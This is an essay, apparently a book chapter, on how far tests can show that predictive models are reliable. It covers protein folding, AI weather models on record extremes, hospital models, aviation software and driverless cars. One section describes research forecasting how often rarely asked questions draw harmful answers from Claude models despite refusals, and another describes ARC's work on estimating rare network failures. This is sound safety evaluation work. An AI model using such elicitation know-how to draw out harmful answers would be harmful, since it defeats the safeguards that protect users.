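Biologists test predictions of protein structure in a competition called CASP, held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones. In 2020, the neural network AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best team's typical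 error was nearly three times as large. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that deep networks often make such predictions without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured.

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both have a steady supply of outcomes. A forecaster learns within days whether she was right, and laboratories determine thousands of protein structures a year. The underlying processes are also stable, because the physics of air and amino acids doesn't change from year to year. And the tests closely match the use, since ECMWF scores the forecasts it issues and CASP tests predictions on proteins whose shapes biologists wanted to know. The hospital is in a weaker position on all three counts, because it waits a year for each outcome, surgeons change their criteria, and its test covered the patients of one place and time.

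Even AlphaFold's tests were less representative than they look. Its developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while a CASP round covers around a hundred. Each round includes only proteins whose shapes laboratories have managed to measure, which excludes most proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold also attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, but biologists can check those scores against outcomes mainly for proteins whose shapes can be measured.

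### Record-breaking weather

As the climate warms, temperatures go beyond any in the years the learned models were trained on. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three learned models on such cases. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every value at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with a single heatwave contributing many of the heat records.

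Over all days, two of the three learned models predicted temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, and all three predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every forecast range. The learned models forecast too little heat on the hottest days and too little cold on the coldest, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues explain that a learned model interpolates between past weather patterns, so its forecasts behave as if they had a ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data, while the equations of physics have no such ceiling.

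Two studies from October 2026 complicate the apparently clear case for causal explanation, which is that the failure follows naturally from how the models work but did not show in the overall scores.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a test restricted to days when a record was broken leaves out false alarms, so it favours a forecaster who predicts records too often. The first author of the earlier study is a co-author. They compared HRES with three learned models on the weather of 2022. The table converts their rates for heat into numbers per 1,000 records that occurred.

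| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES missed 263 fewer heat records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms. A city that acts on the forecasts as they stand should therefore prefer HRES if a missed record does it more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora if it does less. Which model is better depends on the user, and further study of the weather or the models would not change that.

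Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from the information in the forecasts and found that the four models had similar amounts of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference was miscalibration, which a user can correct, as with forecaster C's overcautious rain forecasts. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that for 2020 HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught, even after they adjusted each model's forecasts up or down to trade misses against false alarms. The two studies used different years, model versions and reference data, so it is still unclear how much information the learned models lack.

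Wessel and colleagues object to the comparison. Developers trained these models to minimise squared error, so the models' best forecast is the conditional expectation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 41°C and a 90% chance of 35°C, and the record is 40°C. The conditional expectation is 35.6°C, far below the record, even though the model has the probabilities right. HRES instead forecasts one physically possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 41°C.

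They therefore compared ensembles, which give probabilities. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave the same ranking, but the margins were smaller, at 10% and 7%.

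The result covers one variable in one year, and it depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but share only 317,268. When Wessel and colleagues used the first reconstruction instead of the second, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better at some ranges. They do not claim that learned models can extrapolate without limit, and results for wind, storms and heavy rain may differ.

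Zhang and colleagues had expected ensemble models to share the weakness because they learn from the same historical data. But the ensembles outperformed the physics-based model for heat in 2022. The argument from how the models work was a good reason to test them on records, but it did not establish how the next generation would perform.

### Good scores that did not carry over

A network can also predict well within its training conditions without having learned the law that produces the outcomes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would generalize from these examples according to Newton's law. When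 they searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they got what they call a "nonsensical force law".

Suppose a network has trained only on planets around stars as massive as the Sun. It could learn to predict the length of a planet's year from its distance to the star alone, and would correctly predict one year at the Earth's distance. Around a star four times as massive, a planet at that distance completes its orbit in half a year, so the network would predict twice the correct length. An astronomer who knew Newton's law of gravitation would get both cases right.

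Vafa and colleagues' test is indirect, because a network might use something like Newton's law to predict paths and still fail to apply it to a new task after a few examples. The result is strong evidence against the idea that accurate predictions must come from the right theory, but weaker evidence against using the network for more planets of the kind it was trained on.

The best-known medical example is a model that the health-records company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic revised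 the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

In 2024, another Michigan team found that the original model did about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Tests that included later predictions had counted successes on patients whose doctors already suspected it, when a warning was of little use. A test can therefore fail to represent use because of when the predictions are made, even if every patient comes from the right hospital.

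In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that such a failure can depend on chance. They trained groups of networks identically except for the random numbers that set the starting point. In one experiment, 50 image classifiers scored almost identically on the usual held-out test but differed much more on blurred or otherwise altered pictures. Networks that screened photographs of the eye for diabetic damage showed the same pattern when the photographs came from a type of camera not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues called the problem underspecification, because the training data and the test together do not determine which of many equally good networks the engineers will get.

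In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared hundreds of image classifiers and found that, for many kinds of shift, scores on the shifted test rose nearly linearly with scores on the ordinary test. Exceptions included some medical images. The separation theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues covers the worst case, in which identical scores can accompany an accuracy gap of almost any size. The hospital cannot tell from the original test which of these situations it is in. It could learn a good deal by training several copies of its network with different random numbers and checking where they disagree, which requires neither outcomes nor an explanation of how the network works.

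### Predicting an agent's decisions

The same difficulty arises in predicting what a system will do, rather than whether it will be right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which of an agent's decisions an observer can rule out in a changed setting if she has only watched the agent in the original one. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to do well on some measure of success. It acts on an internal causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and so implies what would happen if someone set one of them from outside. The observer knows what the agent did and what followed, but not which causal model it uses.

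In their simplest example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Z is 1 if a patient's blood pressure is in a certain range and 0 otherwise, and a good outcome scores 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. The table shows the outcomes under two causal models, with the outcome of A listed first and the outcome of B second.

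| Patient type | Z without the second drug | Original setting, both models: A, B | Z set to 1, first model: A, B | Z set to 1, second model: A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in the original setting, where B is the better treatment. Once every patient takes the second drug, an agent with the first model will choose B and an agent with the second will choose A. An observer who has data only from the original setting cannot predict which treatment the agent will choose, however much data there is.

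She can still put bounds on each treatment's success rate. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose Z was already 1. Among these, A succeeds only for type 4, which is 20% of all patients, and B succeeds for both types, which together are 40%. For the other 60%, nobody has observed what either treatment does when Z is 1, so a causal model that fits the data may imply anything from complete failure to complete success. The success rate is therefore between 20% and 80% for A and between 40% and 100% for B. Because these ranges overlap, she can't rule out either treatment.

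Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients already had Z equal to 1, and that among those 90, B succeeded for 80 and A for 30. B's success rate with the second drug would lie between 80% and 90%, and A's between 30% and 40%. The agent would not choose A, whatever its causal model. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. If a third treatment, C, succeeded for 75 of the 90, its range would be 75% to 85%. The observer could still rule out A, but could not say whether the agent would choose B or C, so the agent would be weakly but not strongly predictable.

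Bellot and colleagues proved that this comparison of ranges is exact for interventions like the second drug. Whenever the ranges overlap, two causal models fit the data but lead to different decisions. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule anything out.

The basic result assumes that the agent has learned the right frequencies in the original setting, always takes the action its causal model ranks highest, and pursues the measure of success the observer has in mind. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption and usually get wider ranges. Real systems may satisfy none of these assumptions exactly, so the result is best read as a limit on what an observer can learn by watching the agent under favourable conditions. The limit does not apply to someone who can test the agent. A tester could describe patients on the second drug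 to the medical AI, record its choice, and learn in one step what she could never learn from the original data.

Data from several settings narrow the ranges, and data from enough settings can determine the causal model. Bellot and colleagues cite a 2024 result of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

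The medical example helps show why. Suppose a tester varies the share of patients who take the second drug. If the first causal model is true, B is the better treatment at every share. If the second is true, B is better by 0.2 for patients as a whole without the drug, and A is better by 0.4 with it, so A becomes the better choice once the share passes one third. An agent that chooses correctly at every share, whichever model is true, must have learned something that distinguishes the two models. The tester can also calculate the ratio of the two effects from the share at which the agent switches.

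Given the theorem, someone who distrusts a system because it may have learned only correlations can accept success across many deliberate changes as evidence that it has learned causes. But the theorem concerns what the agent has learned about its environment and doesn't provide a readable account of its internals. It also requires success across far more changes than a hospital or a weather service would normally test.

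### Tests under deliberate changes of condition

The way to settle the question for a particular system is to change the conditions on purpose and measure how the score changes. An ordinary held-out test draws its cases at random from the same collection as the training cases, so the conditions stay the same. The engineers could instead train the network without any scans from one hospital, one make of scanner or one year, then test it on those scans. If the error rate stays near 2%, the network does not depend on that condition. If it rises to 8%, the hospital knows which change to watch for. Wessel and colleagues recommend a version of this for weather models, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

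Such tests also allow a modest guarantee about untested conditions. Suppose engineers test one fixed network at 19 hospitals that played no part in its training, and a twentieth hospital is exchangeable with them. By the reasoning behind conformal prediction, the network has a 1 in 20 chance of doing worse at the twentieth than at any of the other 19. The guarantee depends on the number of hospitals, and a million scans from one hospital count as a single case, so a very large test can still be a poor guide to a new hospital.

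The twentieth hospital may differ from the others in a way that matters, so its managers should also test the network on their own past patients before relying on it.

Testers cannot produce some changes in advance. Meteorologists can partly address this by testing models on simulated weather from a warmer climate, though the results are only as reliable as the simulation. A hospital has no comparable simulation of a disease that has not appeared yet or an implant that nobody has designed. An account of what the network responds to in a scan may be the only evidence available before the first such patients arrive.

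## How rare the failure that matters is

A test can include the same kinds of patient a hospital will treat and still be too small to reveal a failure that happens once in a million scans. The doctors may accept a network that is wrong for 2% of patients if most of its errors cause only a wasted appointment or a short delay. But the network might also, very occasionally, give a near-zero probability of surgery to a patient with a torn aorta, who could die within hours. If it made no error of this kind on the 10,000 test scans, how common could the error still be?

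If the failure has probability p on each scan and the scans are independent, the chance of no failures in n scans is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would make no failures less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

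For 10,000 clean scans the bound is 0.03%, much tighter than the 1.2% that Hoeffding's inequality would give. But if hospitals used the network on a million scans a year, a failure rate at that bound would still mean 300 missed aortas a year. 3,000 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and it takes 3 million to support a claim that it is below one in a million. A single failure during the test raises the bound for n trials to about 4.7/n, so supporting the one-in-a-million claim would take about 4.7 million trials.

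The same formula works for hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, someone would have to run it for about 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation authorities have required that catastrophic failures in a civil aircraft happen less than once in a billion hours of flight (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

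In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for at least another t hours without one. After a thousand failure-free hours, she would be 95% confident only about the next 53. If she wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, she has to be nearly convinced that the program is that reliable before the test begins.

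Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence usually fell far short of justifying such a strong prior belief. For example, if a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will not be reliable enough. Testing and repairing a program also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

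Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a flight-control system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take 1.1 million years on average when testing a single copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

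They also asked whether knowledge of a system's structure could shorten the test. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then measure the individual failure rates in a test of reasonable length and calculate how often versions would fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence implied. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often versions fail together, which would require the original long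 test.

Understanding a system's internals may not remove the need to count its failures. The three-version calculation started from a correct description of how the parts fit together, but it could still be wrong by several orders of magnitude because it relied on one assumption that nobody could test.

Manufacturers and regulators went ahead anyway. The Airbus A320 depends on software to fly. *Design for Validation*, a paper from the same period, calls the move to such aircraft premature and quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software.

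Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They stood by their basic message but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Confidence then depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the testers can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. The hospital, for example, could run its network on a billion artificial scans within weeks, but nobody would know which of the imaginary patients needed surgery.

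### The record of driverless cars

Another way to collect enough trials is to release the system and count its failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

| Claim about deaths, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
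| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row is the 3/n bound. The other rows use a bell curve to approximate the number of deaths, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is sound, though the error can make the task look too easy as well as too hard. One of Kalra and Paddock's formulas gives 78 million miles for a fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, but even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

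The largest record available comes from Waymo (2026), which reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. The company counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

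Waymo's published rates imply 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 50. A count of 3 could easily occur by chance if the true average were 5, but would be very unlikely if it were above 9. The fleet's rate is therefore almost certainly below 0.04 per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers. The human figure may be too low, because Waymo did not adjust it for crashes not reported to the police.

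The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for each of the three cities in the next table because its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries there. The 3/n bound shows how high the true crash rate in each city could plausibly still be.

| City | Million miles driven | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers' rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
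| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Only in Los Angeles is the clean record enough, by itself, to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

The record also does not establish that the cars cause fewer deaths. Even if nobody had died over the 220.6 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, whose comparison covers only city streets, not freeways. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a fleet with so few serious injuries, but this is an inference from serious-injury crashes to fatal ones.

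The calculation also assumes the miles are independent trials of one system. Waymo updates its software, and a faulty update could affect every car on the same day. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time.

The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the institute cannot calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, its record supports a strong claim about injuries without any explanation of how the software makes decisions. But Waymo could collect that record only by putting the cars on public roads before anyone knew how often they would injure people.

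### Forecasting from near misses

A tester who records only whether each trial failed loses the information in near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that draws a refusal on one run may draw a harmful answer on another. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Even if a thousand questions all draw refusals, some may have been much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer. A tester can find out which ones by asking each question many times, or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

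Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Each time n increases tenfold, ln(1/p) shrinks by roughly the same factor. The table uses an invented factor of 0.75.

| n | ln(1/p) | p | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
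| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.4% | Forecast |

The researchers estimated the factor for each behaviour from the ten highest scores in a small test. Their main experiments used up to 100,000 computer-written questions about each of 19 dangerous substances. They took 100 to 1,000 of these questions as the test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some forecasts missed badly, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. For a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, the average error was a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

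Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but isn't quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most effective question would work more than half the time.

These forecasts are useful and require no knowledge of the model's internals. But the researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and they drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. They think forecasts for billions of questions would need only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here: a statistical model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may be wrong about extremely rare ones, and nobody can check its accuracy for those.

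The method also needs inputs that come close to causing the failure. Network B has a step that responds only to pacemakers, so all scans without a pacemaker are equally far from triggering it. The ten highest scores in the hospital's test would carry no information about that step, and a forecast based on them would be wrong even if they fell neatly on a line. Jones and colleagues' method suits failures that many slightly different inputs can cause, some more effectively than others.

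### Estimating failure from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to ARC Prize) hopes to estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened in testing. One of its researchers describes the programme in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants a method that calculates how often a network will fail from its parameters, without assuming that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Engineers could then adjust the network until the estimate was low enough.

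Suppose a network with a single step receives two independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and returns three times the first plus four times the second. A result above 25 counts as a failure. Someone who tried 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude only that the failure rate was below 0.03%. But the rate can be calculated from the settings 3 and 4. The results follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so their standard deviation is 5. A failure is a result more than five standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.

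In a larger network, each layer distorts the curve, so ARC's algorithm passes summary statistics called cumulants from each layer to the next. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. The group's guiding conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any desired precision, some method of this kind performs at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random settings.

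ARC reports an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when the settings are random and the inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm estimates the network's average output, which is easier than estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate such probabilities in small trained language models. Their methods that extrapolated from the models' activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, in which a tester favours inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

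The estimator is still far from working on large models. A trained network has structure that a network with random settings lacks, and a failure that matters may depend on that structure. ARC hopes to record the structure as it forms and feed it to the estimator, but its researcher admits that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The inputs are another obstacle, because nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC would estimate that distribution from samples because users' questions, unlike the network's settings, have not gone through a training process that rewards looking good.

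ARC also starts its estimates by presuming that quantities are independent unless someone has found a reason they are not. The same presumption misled engineers about programs written by separate teams. ARC answers that whenever the presumption fails, some structure explains the failure, and that an estimator can account for this structure once someone has found it. That may be true, but until someone finds the structure, there is no warning that the presumption has failed.

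### Severe tests

Engineers test a bridge by loading it well beyond its normal use, rather than by waiting for a million ordinary days of traffic. If it holds, they trust it with lighter loads. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a fault had there been one. On this view, calculations based on random trials overstate how hard it is to detect rare failures, because a good tester concentrates on the cases where failure is most likely.

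Testing directly on the conditions where a system fails can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is badly blurred around the aorta, and the network misses torn aortas only on such scans. If the hospital collects 3,000 blurred scans and the network handles all of them correctly, its failure rate on blurred scans is below 0.1%, and its overall failure rate is below one in a million. A test on randomly chosen scans would have needed 3 million of them to show this.

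Nearly all of that gain depends on assuming that the network never fails on a clear scan. If the hospital cannot rule out such failures, its evidence about the clear scans, which are 99.9% of the total, is still the original test, and that test allows a failure rate as high as 0.03%.

The corresponding assumption is well supported for a bridge, because engineers know that more weight means more strain. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no such scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events that need not look extreme. Jones and colleagues add that someone who deliberately searches for failures may look in the wrong place, or find failures too rare to matter in practice.

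Severe testing therefore needs some theory of where failures lie. If that theory comes from medicine or a list of past accidents, the tester doesn't need to examine the system's internals. But she would have no reason to collect scans with pacemakers for network B unless she already suspected that they caused errors, and an engineer who had found the pacemaker step could tell her to collect them. Ordinary trials on those scans would quickly confirm or refute the engineer's account, because the failure is common among those patients.

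### Counting rare failures in small networks

Researchers could compare these methods fairly on small trained networks, because they can count even the very rare failures of such networks. A network that processes a million inputs a second processes 86 billion a day, so a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about 86 times a day. A program would have to be able to recognise the failure from the output.

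Before the count, three teams would each estimate the failure probability of every network. The first would extrapolate from 10,000 random trials, the second would choose its own 10,000 inputs, and the third would have 10,000 trials plus the network's settings. The set should include some networks whose failures produce near misses and some, like network B, whose failures do not. If the third team were usually within a factor of ten while the others were often wrong by a factor of a thousand, that would show that knowing a network's internals helps estimate the probability of rare failures.

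The researchers could repeat the contest with larger networks until counting took too much computation. Beyond that size they would be extrapolating again, but developers of large language models could check some of the results against real use. Their systems answer billions of queries a day, so they could publish forecasts of rare failures before releasing a model and compare them with the failures logged afterwards.

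## Whether the prediction is used to change the outcome

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, so forecasters can still check its accuracy when people act on it. Hospitals predict which patients will die so that doctors can save some of them, and when doctors save a patient who was predicted to die, the prediction looks wrong. A test on past patients, however large, measures how often a network was right before doctors began to act on its predictions.

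### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

The umbrella decision depends on E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases observed with x, such as cloudy days. The rain dance decision depends on E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone imposed x on every case. Suppose the dancers perform on one day in eight, when clouds are already gathering. It rains on 60% of those days and 20% of the others, so it rains on 25% of days overall. A forecaster who knows a dance is under way is right to put the chance of rain at 60%. But if dancing has no effect and the official orders a dance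 every day, it will still rain on only 25% of days.

Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two needs with a formula. If π is the payoff, X₀ the decision and Y the outcome, then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. An umbrella is more useful in the rain, so the size of this effect depends on Y, and the decision-maker has to predict Y. The product on the right is the effect of the decision through Y, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella does not change the rain, so the product is zero. A rain dance has no direct effect on the payoff, so only the product matters.

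Some medical decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Recovery from a hip or knee replacement takes months, so the operation is wasted on a patient who soon dies of something else. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery among American Medicare patients. They left out the first month because the operation itself may cause deaths then. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the held-out patients whose predicted risk was in the top tenth. A hospital could use these predictions to offer the operations to other patients first, without knowing why the high-risk patients die.

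Choosing a treatment usually requires causal knowledge, because a treatment is meant to change the outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heart disease model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model predicts an 11% risk over five years for one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Changing only the entry for medication lowers the predicted risk to 8%. She should not stop taking her tablets on that basis, because the difference probably arises from doctors prescribing them to people who are already at higher risk.

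Invented figures for 1,000 people show how this can happen.

| Long history of high blood pressure | People on the drug | Their risk | People not on the drug | Their risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 450 | 12% | 50 | 16% |
| No | 50 | 4% | 450 | 6% |
| Everyone | 500 | 11.2% | 500 | 7% |

The drug lowers the risk in both rows, but people who take it have a higher risk overall because most of them have a long history of high blood pressure. If all 1,000 people took it, their average risk would be 8%, and if none did, it would be 11%. A statistician can calculate these averages only if someone recorded the history and nothing else distinguishes the people who take the drug. Without that record, she would have only the misleading figures in the bottom row.

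### The asthma patients

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 people with pneumonia. Its doctors send the 1,000 who have asthma straight to intensive care, where 5% of them die. 20% of them would die without it. The other 9,000 get ordinary care, and 10% of them die. A network trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else.

The network is perfectly calibrated overall and within each group. The managers, who are short of beds, then decide to treat at home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. Deaths among the patients with asthma rise from 50 to 200. The network had correctly estimated the risk of death for patients with asthma when they were treated in hospital, but the managers needed to know the risk if those patients were treated at home. A larger test at the same hospital would not have revealed the danger, because the doctors there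 never sent a patient with asthma home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that came close to this situation. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's features.

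The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals had usually sent those with asthma directly to intensive care and the treatment had worked well. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore never used the networks on patients, and chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

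Their worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

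Caruana and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use models people can read. The case partly supports this, because the researchers found these patterns by reading a model, without suspecting asthma or chest pain beforehand. But the asthma rule described the records accurately, and the researchers recognised the danger only because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals had given these patients extra care. They could not have learned either fact from the model, however well they understood it.

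QRISK3, which British doctors use to help decide whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, but its developers ignored whether people in their data began taking statins after the study started. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people later took statins, and van Geloven and colleagues warn that the patient's risk without statins might not be low.

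### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

When a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it may change the outcomes the model predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a distribution shift that results from using the model. Unlike a change in scanners or patients, this shift occurs only when people act on the predictions.

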